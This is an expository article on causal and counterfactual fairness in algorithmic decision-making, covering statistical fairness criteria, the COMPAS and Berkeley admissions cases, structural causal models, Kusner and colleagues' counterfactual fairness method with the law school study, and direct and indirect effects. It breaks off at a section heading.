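# Causal and counterfactual fairness, and what its difficulties mean for causal definitions of deception

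## Why fairness researchers turned from statistics to causal models

Causal fairness is a family of definitions of discrimination, mostly for decisions that computer programs make or help to make. Banks, courts, employers and universities use programs trained on past records to predict, for example, who will repay a loan or commit another crime. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study when such predictions discriminate on a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which a decision must not discriminate. Their early definitions mostly compared groups, for example by how often the program accepts men and women or how often it is wrong about each. Under a causal definition, discrimination depends on whether a person's race or sex influenced the decision, and by what route. Determining this requires assumptions about causes that are not contained in any table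 of results. AI safety researchers have since used the same mathematics to define deception in AI systems, where the cause of an output matters as well as how often the output is false.

### The statistical criteria

Suppose a bank lends on a program's advice. Let A be the protected attribute, with values 0 and 1 for two groups. Let Y be the true outcome, which is 1 if the applicant would repay, and Ŷ the prediction, which is 1 if the program predicts repayment and the bank therefore lends. Hiding A from the program rarely prevents discrimination, because a program can usually reconstruct the attribute from other features, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call "redundant encodings". So researchers began to inspect the predictions instead, using statistical criteria. These are conditions that one can check from the joint distribution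 of A, Y and Ŷ alone, that is, from how often each combination of their values occurs. Five of these criteria come up very often.

- Demographic parity: the bank lends to the same share of each group. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).
- Equality of opportunity: among people who would repay, the bank lends to the same share of each group. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1). This share is the true positive rate, or TPR.
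- Equalized odds: the same equality holds among people who would repay and also among people who would default. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) for y = 0 and y = 1. The share of would-be defaulters who get a loan is the false positive rate, or FPR.
- Predictive parity: among people who get a loan, the same share of each group repays. P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1). This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV.
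- Calibration, for programs that output a score S instead of a yes or no: people with the same score repay at the same rate whichever group they belong to. P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1) for every s.

Demographic parity is the simplest of these, and Hardt and colleagues think it is seriously flawed. A bank can satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. If the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity also rules out a program that predicts repayment perfectly. Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead, which a perfect predictor always satisfies.

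### Why the criteria conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. It found a disparity in error rates: among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups, a property known as predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, and that given the data some conflict of this kind was unavoidable.

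Her argument needs only a little bookkeeping. Take N people, of whom a fraction p reoffend; p is the base rate. The tool correctly flags TPR × pN of them. A fraction PPV of all its flags are correct, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Divide the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend, and the result is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.8 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In the first group, the tool flags 400 of the 500 reoffenders and 100 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second, it flags 160 of the 200 reoffenders and 40 of the 800 others, a false positive rate of 5%. People who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group, although the tool catches the same share of reoffenders and flagged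 people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups. One can equalize the false positive rates only by letting PPV or TPR differ between the groups.

In the Florida records that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. By the formula, this difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants, even if PPV and TPR were the same for both groups. The rest of ProPublica's gap arises because the tool also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

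In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a companion result for scores. Their first condition is a strict form of calibration, in which, for example, 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 turn out positive. The other two are balance conditions. The average score of people who turn out positive, y, must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who turn out negative, x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, which gives x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. So no score meets all three conditions unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Asking for approximate fairness helps little, because Kleinberg and colleagues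 also show that the conditions can be nearly met only when prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

Someone could accept these theorems, decide that wrongful flags matter more than predictive parity, and carry on with statistics, so the theorems do not by themselves favour causal thinking. But they do mean that the choice between fairness measures has to rest on something other than the statistics, and it was natural to ask what.

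### One distribution, two situations

Hardt and colleagues raise a more damaging objection in the same paper that proposed equalized odds. They describe two situations that look very different morally but produce identical statistics.

Suppose two lenders each serve two ethnic groups, here coded A = 1 and A = −1, and each uses the most accurate score it can build. The heritage lender knows what language applicants speak at home, which reveals their group, and their financial record, which is related to group only through their tendency to repay. Its best score is the record plus the group code, so two applicants with the same record get different scores because of their ethnicity. The wealth lender uses only wealth. One group is richer on average, but at any given level of wealth both groups repay equally often. Most people would call the heritage lender's score profiling, but would at least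 hesitate to say the same of the wealth lender's.

The two lenders' statistics can nonetheless match exactly. At the heritage lender, suppose 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 repay, and the record follows a bell curve centred on 1 for people who repay and on −1 for people who do not. The score adds the group code to the record, so in group 1 it centres on 2 for the 88% who repay and on 0 for the 12% who do not. In either group, someone with score r then repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2r)). Suppose wealth at the other lender has the same distribution in each group as this score, and repayment depends on wealth by the same formula. Every combination of group, score and outcome is then equally frequent at both lenders, so any criterion that uses only these frequencies must give the same verdict on both scores.

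The standard fix has the same problem. To satisfy equalized odds, both lenders should subtract the group code from the score. For the heritage lender, this removes the profiling and leaves the financial record. For the wealth lender, it marks down every member of the richer group and marks up every member of the poorer one, which the paper calls "corrective discrimination". Some people would defend that policy, but it is hardly the same as ceasing to profile.

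Hardt and colleagues presented this as a limit of their method but kept the method, for a decent reason. An outsider who has the records can check whether a statistical criterion holds. Companies often publish their scores but not how they compute them, and anyone who goes beyond the joint distribution must make assumptions about what the features mean.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, drew the opposite lesson, that the argument about fairness is really about those assumptions. They ask the analyst to name "resolving variables", which the protected attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. If we accept wealth as one, the wealth lender's score counts as non-discriminatory, but the heritage lender's does not, because ethnicity affects that score through home language, which is not a resolving variable.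 They prove that no criterion based on the joint distribution can in general detect this difference.

One weakness of the proof is that the two situations imply different patterns of independence between variables, so they can share a distribution only if some variables are independent without the causal structure forcing them to be. Causal researchers often assume that such coincidences do not happen. Under this assumption, called faithfulness, one can sometimes tell the two situations apart from data. Kilbertus and colleagues answer that designed predictors routinely violate faithfulness. This seems right to me for scores, because an optimal score is designed to contain everything the features reveal about the outcome, which makes group and outcome independent given the score.

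### The Berkeley admissions case

The idea of a resolving variable comes from a dispute over graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the autumn of 1973 the university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied and about 35% of the 4,321 women. Departments make the admission decisions, so Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell compared men and women within each department, and the gap vanished (*Science*, 1975). In the six largest departments combined, the gap had been wider, at 45% of men against 30% of women (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, 1998).

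| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Women were admitted at higher rates than men in four of the six departments. But more than half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while over 90% of the women applied to the other four. Freedman and colleagues calculate that if men and women had applied to the departments in the same proportions, the admission rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

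In the Berkeley admissions data, demographic parity fails overall but roughly holds within each department. The data alone give no reason to prefer the second comparison. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that comparing within departments makes sense only because we take the choice of department to be a cause of the outcome.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causal models, made that reasoning explicit with a diagram. One arrow runs from sex to department choice, because women and men chose differently, and another runs from department choice to admission, because some departments are harder to enter than others. A third arrow runs directly from sex to admission. According to *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Pearl identifies this direct effect with intentional discrimination and treats the path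 through department choice as obscuring it in the raw figures. On this reading, the question for the university is whether sex directly affected admission.

A reader can accept the diagram and still object to the verdict. Bickel and his co-authors themselves wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Someone who thinks that unjust may well call the admissions outcome unfair, even if every committee did nothing wrong.

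The statistician William Kruskal raised a different difficulty at the time: something unrecorded might affect both where people apply and whether they are admitted. His example was state of residence. Preparation could be another such factor. If only exceptionally well-prepared women dared to apply to a mostly male department, equal admission rates there would be a sign of discrimination, because the women should have been admitted at a higher rate.

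In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) re-examined the original conclusion, allowing for such hidden common causes. They used an inequality that the data must satisfy if sex has no direct effect on admission. It involves two numbers for each department. The first is the share of all male applicants to Berkeley who applied to that department and were admitted, or the same share for women, whichever is larger. The second is the equivalent figure for those who applied there and were rejected. The two numbers must not add up to more than 1. The Berkeley data easily satisfy this condition, and the paper concludes that fairness is "undecidable" from them, because the same figures could have arisen with or without direct discrimination.

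The test is weak here. In the table above, the sum never exceeds about a third. Even if all six departments had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the sum would have stayed below one half and the data would have passed. Nobody would believe in the hidden cause needed to explain such figures without discrimination, but they would reject it because of what they know about universities, since the admissions records alone could not rule it out.

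### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

Kruskal's objection depends on the difference between observing and intervening. When we compare men and women within a department, we observe people who chose it. To isolate the direct effect of sex, we would want to know what would happen if people applied there regardless of their own choice. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, stresses that adjusting for an intermediate variable does not disable the paths that run through it. Adjustment only matches people who happen to have the same value of that variable, and they may differ in other ways as a result.

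Structural causal models make the difference precise. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, follow Pearl in defining a causal model as a triple (U, V, F). V is the set of variables we observe. U is the set of background factors, which we do not observe and which nothing in V causes. F is a set of equations, one for each variable in V, that give its value as a function of its direct causes and of background factors. Pearl's reading of Berkeley becomes

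sex = f₁(U₁)

department = f₂(sex, U₂)

admission = f₃(sex, department, U₃).

The causal diagram has an arrow to each variable from every observed variable on the right-hand side of its equation. Kruskal's worry is that the background factors U₂ and U₃ have something in common. Together with probabilities for the background factors, the equations determine how often every combination of observed values occurs. But the frequencies don't determine the equations, since different sets of equations can yield the same frequencies, as the two lenders' do.

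An intervention sets a variable to a value by replacing the equation that normally determines it, leaving the other equations unchanged. Intervening on department choice, for example, replaces the second equation with "department = C". Researchers write the resulting chance of admission as P(admission | do(department = C)), whereas P(admission | department = C) is the chance among people who chose C themselves. The two can differ greatly. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) remark in *Causal Inference in Statistics* that ice cream sales and crime rise together, but nobody expects to affect crime by intervening on ice cream sales.

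Interventions describe what would happen across a population. A counterfactual concerns one individual: what would have happened to this same person, with the same background factors, under an intervention. Computing one takes three steps. Suppose a single equation governs exam scores,

score = 50 + 10 × course + U,

where "course" is 1 for students who took a preparatory course and 0 for the rest, and U, which averages zero, stands for everything else about the student. Maria did not take the course and scored 58. What would she have scored with it?

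1. Abduction: use what we observed to work out the background factors. Since 58 = 50 + 0 + U, Maria's U is 8.
2. Action: intervene by setting course to 1.
3. Prediction: solve the altered model with Maria's own U. Her score would have been 50 + 10 + 8 = 68.

The average student would score 60 if made to take the course. Maria's score is 68 instead because it includes what we inferred about her from her actual result in the abduction step. In richer models, the evidence is usually consistent with several values of U, so the answer is a probability distribution instead of a single number.

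The answer also depends on the equation in a way that no experiment can check. Suppose U is distributed symmetrically around zero, and consider a rival equation in which the score is still 50 + U without the course but is 60 − U with it. A randomised trial would produce the same spread of scores under either equation, centred on 50 without the course and on 60 with it. Yet under the rival equation Maria would have scored 52, so the course would have lowered her score. To choose between 68 and 52, we would have to see the same student take the same exam both with and without the course, which is impossible. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that specifying F is a strong assumption. They make it anyway because they want to treat the protected attribute as this example treats the course, and to call a prediction fair to an individual only if its distribution would have been the same had that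 attribute been different.

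## Counterfactual fairness and how a predictor is made to satisfy it

Kusner and colleagues express their requirement as an equation and give a procedure for building predictors that meet it.

### The definition

Let X stand for everything we observe about someone apart from the protected attribute A. In the slightly simpler notation that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018) adopted in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, a predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

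P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y, every combination of x and a that can occur, and every other value a′ that A could take.

The facts to the right of each bar describe an actual person and are the same on both sides. We use them to infer the person's background factors, a step called abduction. Ŷ(a) is the prediction when A keeps its real value a. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction when we set A to a′, recompute every variable that A influences, and keep the background factors fixed. If the facts fit several values of the background factors, each side is a distribution of predictions, and the two distributions must be identical, not just have the same average.

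A weaker requirement, which avoids counterfactuals, is that intervening on A should leave the overall approval rate unchanged, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a′)). Kusner and colleagues reject this because it constrains only an average. Imagine 100 applicants and a lender that would approve 50 of them if all were men and 50 if all were women. The average effect of sex is zero, but the two groups of 50 may have nobody in common. In that case sex decides the outcome for every applicant, with half approved only if they were men and the other half only if they were women. Objecting that effects rarely cancel so neatly also requires a claim about what would have happened to individuals. Kusner and colleagues therefore prefer to make such claims openly, even though no experiment can settle them, as with Maria's exam score.

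### The red car

The first example in "Counterfactual Fairness" is an insurer that wants to predict accident risk, Y. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and also makes people like red cars, X. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do, for reasons unrelated to how they drive. Let A be 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else, and suppose that X = A + U and Y = U.

A driver with A = 1 and X = 1.5 must have U = 0.5. If we set A to 0 and keep her U, her X becomes 0.5.

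| The insurer's price | As she is (A = 1, X = 1.5) | Had A been 0 (X = 0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| X − A | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first insurer's price changes with her race even though the insurer never looks at race, while the second insurer looks at race and sets a price that does not change with it.

This is why dropping A from the inputs, called fairness through unawareness, can create unfairness where there was none. Suppose the two groups are equally large and U has a variance of 1. An insurer that fits a straight line to predict accidents from X alone gets a slope of 0.8 and charges the red-car group 0.8 more on average, even though its members are no more dangerous. If the insurer also includes A, the regression can account for the same car colour indicating a different temper in each group, and the best fit is exactly X − A. Kusner and colleagues prove this for any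 linear model with this structure.

The example also shows how the criterion applies to individuals. Consider a second driver with A = 0 who also has X = 1.5. His U is 1.5, so his fair price is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the first driver. An auditor who matched people by car would find two customers with the same car but different races and prices, and might well report discrimination. Kusner and colleagues would answer that the two drivers differ in temperament, and that neither driver's price would have changed if their race had been different.

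All of this depends on the equation X = A + U, which we assumed. An insurer that used such an equation to set prices by race would have to justify doing so, which may be why insurers have made little use of counterfactual fairness. According to *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025), the idea remains underexplored in insurance because it is hard to specify a good causal model and to turn counterfactual quantities into rules that a regulator could enforce.

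### From the definition to an algorithm

A descendant of A is any variable reachable from A by following the arrows of the causal diagram. The main tool for building fair predictors is the lemma that any function of variables that are not descendants of A is counterfactually fair.

To prove it, we take a variable W that is not a descendant of A. We compute W from its causes, those causes from their own causes, and so on back to the background factors, using each variable's equation. A appears nowhere in this chain, since otherwise W would be a descendant of A. Setting A to a new value replaces only A's own equation, which we don't use to compute W. So for any given background factors, W has the same value whatever value we give A. On both sides of the definition, we infer the background factors from the same facts, so W has the same distribution on both sides, and so does anything we compute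 only from non-descendants of A.

Background factors are never descendants of A, because nothing in the model causes them. In the red car example, X changes with A, but X − A equals the background factor U, so a predictor that uses only X − A is counterfactually fair.

Oddly, the lemma also allows a predictor to use the race of a child's mother and still count as counterfactually fair, because the mother's race influences the child's and not the other way round. Kusner and colleagues reply that in such a case the analyst has chosen the protected attributes badly and should add the mother's race to them.

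Applying the lemma to observed variables requires knowing only which of them A influences, and sometimes a partial diagram is enough. Data alone usually leave the direction of some arrows open, so Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, sort variables into definite descendants of A, definite non-descendants and possible descendants. They show that an analyst who also knows that nothing else in the diagram causes A can achieve counterfactual fairness as if the whole diagram were known. But they assume that there are no hidden common causes, an assumption Kruskal doubted in the Berkeley case.

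When every useful variable is a descendant of A, the predictor has to use the background factors, which nobody observes. Kusner and colleagues' algorithm, FairLearning, takes a causal model as given and proceeds as follows.

1. For each person in the training data, draw many values of U from the distribution that the model implies for someone with that x and a.
2. Train a predictor of Y whose only inputs are these draws and any observed non-descendants of A.
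3. For a new person, draw values of U in the same way and report the average prediction.

The program uses A in steps 1 and 3 to interpret the evidence about a person, but A is not an input to the predictor.

However, the averaging in step 3 can make the prediction depend on A again. Suppose exam scores are a noisier measure of ability in one group than in the other. For members of that group, the inferred U stays closer to the overall average, so a very able member gets a lower prediction than she would have got in the other group. This cannot happen if the observed features determine U exactly, as they do in the red car example.

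How much the analyst must assume depends on where the inputs come from. The paper distinguishes three levels.

- Level 1: use only observed variables that are not descendants of A. This requires a rough causal ordering and nothing more, but where A is race or sex, few such variables may exist.
- Level 2: postulate a hidden variable, such as ability, that influences the observed ones with some randomness, and infer it from them.
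- Level 3: postulate exact equations, typically of the form "variable = function of its causes + error". The errors are then simply what is left over after subtracting the predicted part, and they become the inputs.

Each level extracts more information from the data than the one before, and in return the analyst has to defend a stronger assumption.

### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from the score on the entrance exam (the LSAT), the earlier grade-point average (GPA), race and sex. They believed that race and sex influence all the scores and grades, so Level 1 left them with no inputs.

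At Level 2 they postulated a hidden variable K, for knowledge, which influences GPA, LSAT score and first-year grade, as do race and sex. Their predictor, Fair K, uses only the inferred K. At Level 3 they predicted each student's GPA and LSAT score from race and sex, subtracted these predictions from the real figures, and used the differences as inputs to a predictor called Fair Add. For comparison they trained one ordinary model on GPA, LSAT score, race and sex, and another on GPA and LSAT score alone. The errors below are root mean squared errors, which measure how far a typical prediction is from the real grade.

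| Model | Inputs | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | what race and sex do not predict of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

Fairness costs about 5% in accuracy under the stronger assumptions and 6% under the weaker ones, which many people would consider cheap.

The evidence on fairness is thinner. To test the two ordinary models, Full and Unaware, the authors assumed that their Level 2 model was true and used it to simulate students with their actual race and sex, and again with a different race or sex. They then checked whether the predictions shifted. The Full model's predictions shifted when race changed, and the Unaware model's shifted somewhat less. Neither model's predictions shifted much when sex changed, because sex barely affects the scores in the fitted model. The test could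 not have counted against the assumptions behind Fair K, because it was run on data simulated from those assumptions. The authors say that researchers normally assess causal methods on simulated data, and that checking the causal model is a separate task with its own literature. That is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but it leaves open whether Fair K would be fair to actual law students.

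The Level 2 model assumes that K has the same distribution in every group, so it attributes any average gap in scores to direct effects of race and sex. If bad schools have left some students knowing less, K is closer to what those students would have known if schools had treated everyone alike than to what a teacher would call knowledge. The data did not establish that this is the right thing to reward, though one can argue that it is.

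In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) reanalyze the law school data at Level 2, but they correct an existing predictor instead of training a new one. They rank each student's prediction among students of the same race and the same inferred ability, then replace it with the average, across races, of the predictions at that rank. The results depended on how they inferred ability, the hidden variable. With a causal model, as in Kusner and colleagues' work, the error rose by about 5% and less than 1% of the original unfairness remained. With a neural network, the error hardly rose, but a fifth of the unfairness remained. Both figures measure unfairness relative to the study's own estimate of ability, so if that estimate still contains information about race, neither the correction nor the measurement will account for it. Generali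 Lince and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on the causal model.

### Uses in 2026

The most direct use of the definition is to audit an existing program. The auditor generates a counterfactual version of each person and counts how often the decision changes. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes measuring both the share of refusals that become approvals and the share of approvals that become refusals.

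*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the criterion to programs that make a series of decisions about the same person. Its data come from a trial with 207 patients taking opioid painkillers. Each week for twelve weeks, a program chose between a short automated phone call, a longer automated call and a call from a counsellor, based partly on how much pain the patient reported. Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, so a program that uses these reports unadjusted may deny them calls from the counsellor. The method translates reports between groups by rank, taking the patient's earlier weeks into account. For a patient at the 80th percentile of one group, the counterfactual report is the 80th percentile of the other. The table gives the share of decisions that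 would have changed had the patient's attribute been different.

| Training data | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Includes the attribute | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Omits the attribute | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Corrected by rank | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Omitting the attribute accounts for most of the improvement in fairness here, and for sex it does better than the correction. The study cannot show how much making the policy fair would worsen patients' outcomes, because even a policy that chose calls at random scored about as well as the others on estimated outcomes. The shares in the table also depend on counterfactuals that the same rank method produced, as the authors point out.

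Some recent work skips the causal model. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) compares two ways of generating a counterfactual record. One flips the protected attribute and leaves everything else unchanged. The other has a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, rewrite whatever it predicts the attribute affected, so the language model's guess replaces an explicit causal model. Flipping only the attribute can be worse than guessing, as the red car example shows. If we flip our driver's A to 0 and leave her X at 1.5, the price X stays at 1.5 and passes the test even though it is counterfactually unfair, while the price X − A rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and fails even though it is fair.

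For language models themselves, flipping is the usual method. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts Kusner and colleagues' definition to pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. Flipping is easier to defend here than in the red car case, because whoever writes the prompt controls every word and nothing else in it has to change. However, it tests only the effect of mentioning a group. Demir and colleagues collected about 2,500 such pairs and labelled each by whether the difference ought to matter, because a good answer to a medical question, for instance, may depend on the patient's sex. They found that a standard form of training, which rewards a model for answers that a second program scores highly, improved the answers overall but widened the gaps between groups. When they added a penalty for unequal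 quality within the pairs where the difference should not matter, the gaps narrowed and the answers did not get worse.

Results from swapped prompts need to be compared with a baseline of harmless rewordings. *Compared to What?* (2026) added such rewordings when it repeated an earlier study of racial and gender disparities in the pain treatment that language models recommend. For four of the five significant demographic effects, rewording also had a significant effect. Much of the apparent bias may therefore have been a general sensitivity to wording.

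### When the outcome itself depends on the attribute

Kusner and colleagues also claim that their approach makes the conflict between statistical criteria irrelevant. They argue that if nothing else causes both A and Y, different base rates mean that A is a cause of Y. In that case, they say, a predictor should target not Y but the closest substitute for Y that A does not influence. By construction, this substitute has the same base rate in every group, so the conflict does not arise.

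This changes the target, but the theorem still holds. The old conflict remains when the predictions are compared with what people actually went on to do. How convincing the change is depends on why A affects Y. In another of the paper's examples, a city predicts crime from arrest records, and some neighbourhoods have more arrests because they have more police. Equality of opportunity compares people with the same arrest record, so it inherits whatever bias produced the arrests. Replacing the recorded outcome makes sense here because it is unreliable.

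Loans are a harder case, because a default is a real event that costs the lender money. Suppose prejudiced employers turn away members of one group, who then default more often because they have no job. Even a perfect prediction of who will default violates counterfactual fairness, so Hardt and colleagues' objection to demographic parity applies here too.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, calculated exactly how much accuracy a predictor loses by being counterfactually fair, assuming that A is independent of U and that X and A together determine U. The most accurate fair predictor averages the best unrestricted predictions for the person as she is and for her counterfactual self, weighting each by the size of the corresponding group. For squared error, the loss is the variance of A times the average squared effect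 of A on Y among people with the same U.

In the original red car example, A has no effect on accidents, so making the predictor fair doesn't reduce its accuracy. Now suppose the red-car group lives near more dangerous roads, so that Y = U + 0.4 × A. Our driver's true risk is 0.9, and with A set to 0 it would be 0.5. With groups of equal size, the best fair price for her is 0.7. Every driver in her group pays 0.2 too little and every other driver pays 0.2 too much, so the mean squared error is 0.04. The formula gives the same result, 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.04.

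One reply is that accuracy on biased data is not worth having. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) proves that, when certain kinds of bias affect who ends up in the training data, the counterfactually fair predictor is the most accurate one for the unbiased population. This is a good answer when the records misrepresent the world, but it does not help the bank, whose records may accurately describe an unjust world.

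Silva (2024), one of the original four authors, considers a harder case in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. Suppose two university applicants both scored 70 on a test, but one has a disability that limits how long she can study. She would have scored 85 without it, and he would have scored 55 with it. A fair predictor that averages each person's two scores gives her 77.5 and him 62.5, which reflects how exceptional she is. But she will still have the disability when she starts the course, and her chance of graduating may still be lower than his, so Silva asks whether admitting her would benefit her.

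He answers that a higher risk of failure is no reason for fatalism, and that institutions should share the consequences of failure. Governments or charities could back riskier loans, and universities could make it easy to transfer to a more suitable course. A lender could also use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, then rank the rest fairly. These proposals are sensible, but in making them he concedes that the predictor alone does not solve the problem. Kusner and colleagues made the same concession in 2018, writing that a fair predictor addresses injustice in the world only indirectly, in the hope that fairer decisions will weaken its causes over time.

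### Whether fairness requires it

Another objection is that some fair decisions violate the criterion. Beigang (2020), in *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, imagines a transport department that measures people's driving ability, predicts their accident rates from it, and issues licences based on the predictions. Disability is a protected attribute, and a severe visual impairment reduces driving ability. Someone with such an impairment would have got a different prediction without it, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair, though hardly anyone would call it unjust.

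Beigang argues that counterfactual fairness forbids every influence of the protected attribute A, when only some influences are wrong. A landlord who turns down a tenant because of her religion, ignoring her secure job and good references, gives her religion more weight than it deserves. Beigang therefore proposes that A should affect the prediction no more than it affects the outcome. Where A has no effect on the outcome, this reduces to counterfactual fairness.

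Defenders of the original criterion can reply that visual impairment need not be a protected attribute when the decision is about driving licences. Kusner and colleagues treat the choice of protected attributes as an input to their definition, and Silva insists that this choice is a value judgement which no procedure should make for us. But if visual impairment is unprotected, the criterion would not be violated even if examiners marked visually impaired drivers more harshly than their driving deserved.

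Beigang's own proposal does worse on loans. Prejudiced employers raise the default rate of the group they turn away, so a bank could pass the full effect of that prejudice on to its applicants and still satisfy the modified criterion. The two cases have the same causal structure, since the impairment affects accidents through driving ability and group membership affects default through employment. To permit the first effect and forbid the second, we have to judge the route by which the attribute affects the outcome, and we cannot judge that from the size of the effect.

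## Path-specific fairness and the choice of permitted routes

Path-specific fairness forbids only the effects of the protected attribute A that pass through routes we judge unfair. A licensing office could then consider visual impairment insofar as it affects driving ability, while a bank would have to disregard any effect that group membership has through prejudiced employers. To apply the idea, an analyst has to measure the effect along each route, and someone has to decide which routes are acceptable.

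### Direct and indirect effects

A hypothetical university has two departments. Department 1 admits 60% of its applicants and department 2 admits 20%, and neither treats men and women differently. Among applicants, 70% of the men but only 30% of the women apply to department 1. The university therefore admits 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48% of men and 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 32% of women. We assume for now that no hidden factor influences both the choice of department and the admission decision.

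Let A be 0 for men and 1 for women, and let D be 1 for applicants who get in. The department, M, is a mediator, a variable through which A can affect D. D(a) is the decision if we set A to a. D(a, M(a′)) is the decision if we set A to a but put the applicant in the department they would have chosen if A had been a′. We can define three effects, using E for the average over all applicants.

- Total effect: E[D(1)] − E[D(0)].
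- Natural direct effect: E[D(1, M(0))] − E[D(0)]. Sex changes, but everyone stays in the department they would have chosen as a man.
- Natural indirect effect: E[D(1)] − E[D(1, M(0))]. The committee treats everyone as a woman throughout, and only the choice of department changes.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total. If women at this university chose departments as men do, they would have a 48% chance of admission, the same as men. So the direct effect is zero and the whole gap is indirect.

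Now suppose both departments raise women's admission rates by 16 points, to 76% and 36%.

| | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women, if they chose as men do | Total effect | Direct | Indirect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same rates for both sexes | 48% | 32% | 48% | −16 | 0 | −16 |
| Women's rates 16 points higher | 48% | 48% | 64% | 0 | +16 | −16 |

The second policy satisfies demographic parity exactly, although each department now favours women.

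The size of the direct effect can depend on whose choices are the baseline. If only department 1 favoured women, by 20 points, the average advantage would be 0.7 × 20 = 14 points for applicants who choose departments as men do and 0.3 × 20 = 6 points for those who choose as women do. The definition above gives 14 because it takes men's choices as the baseline. An analyst who used women's choices would report 6 for the same admissions policy.

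The direct effect resembles a legal test. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, cite a 1996 American appeals court ruling that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". They read "everything else" as the applicant's actual qualifications, so the test uses the same counterfactual as the definition of the direct effect.

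That counterfactual is peculiar because it describes someone whom the committee treats as a woman but who chose a department as a man. Nabi and Shpitser explain it with an example from medicine. Smoking exposes people to both nicotine and smoke, but a nicotine patch delivers only the nicotine, so we can picture someone who gets as much nicotine as a smoker without inhaling any smoke. For hiring, they use the example of an experiment in which researchers send out identical résumés under different names.

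### From variables to whole paths

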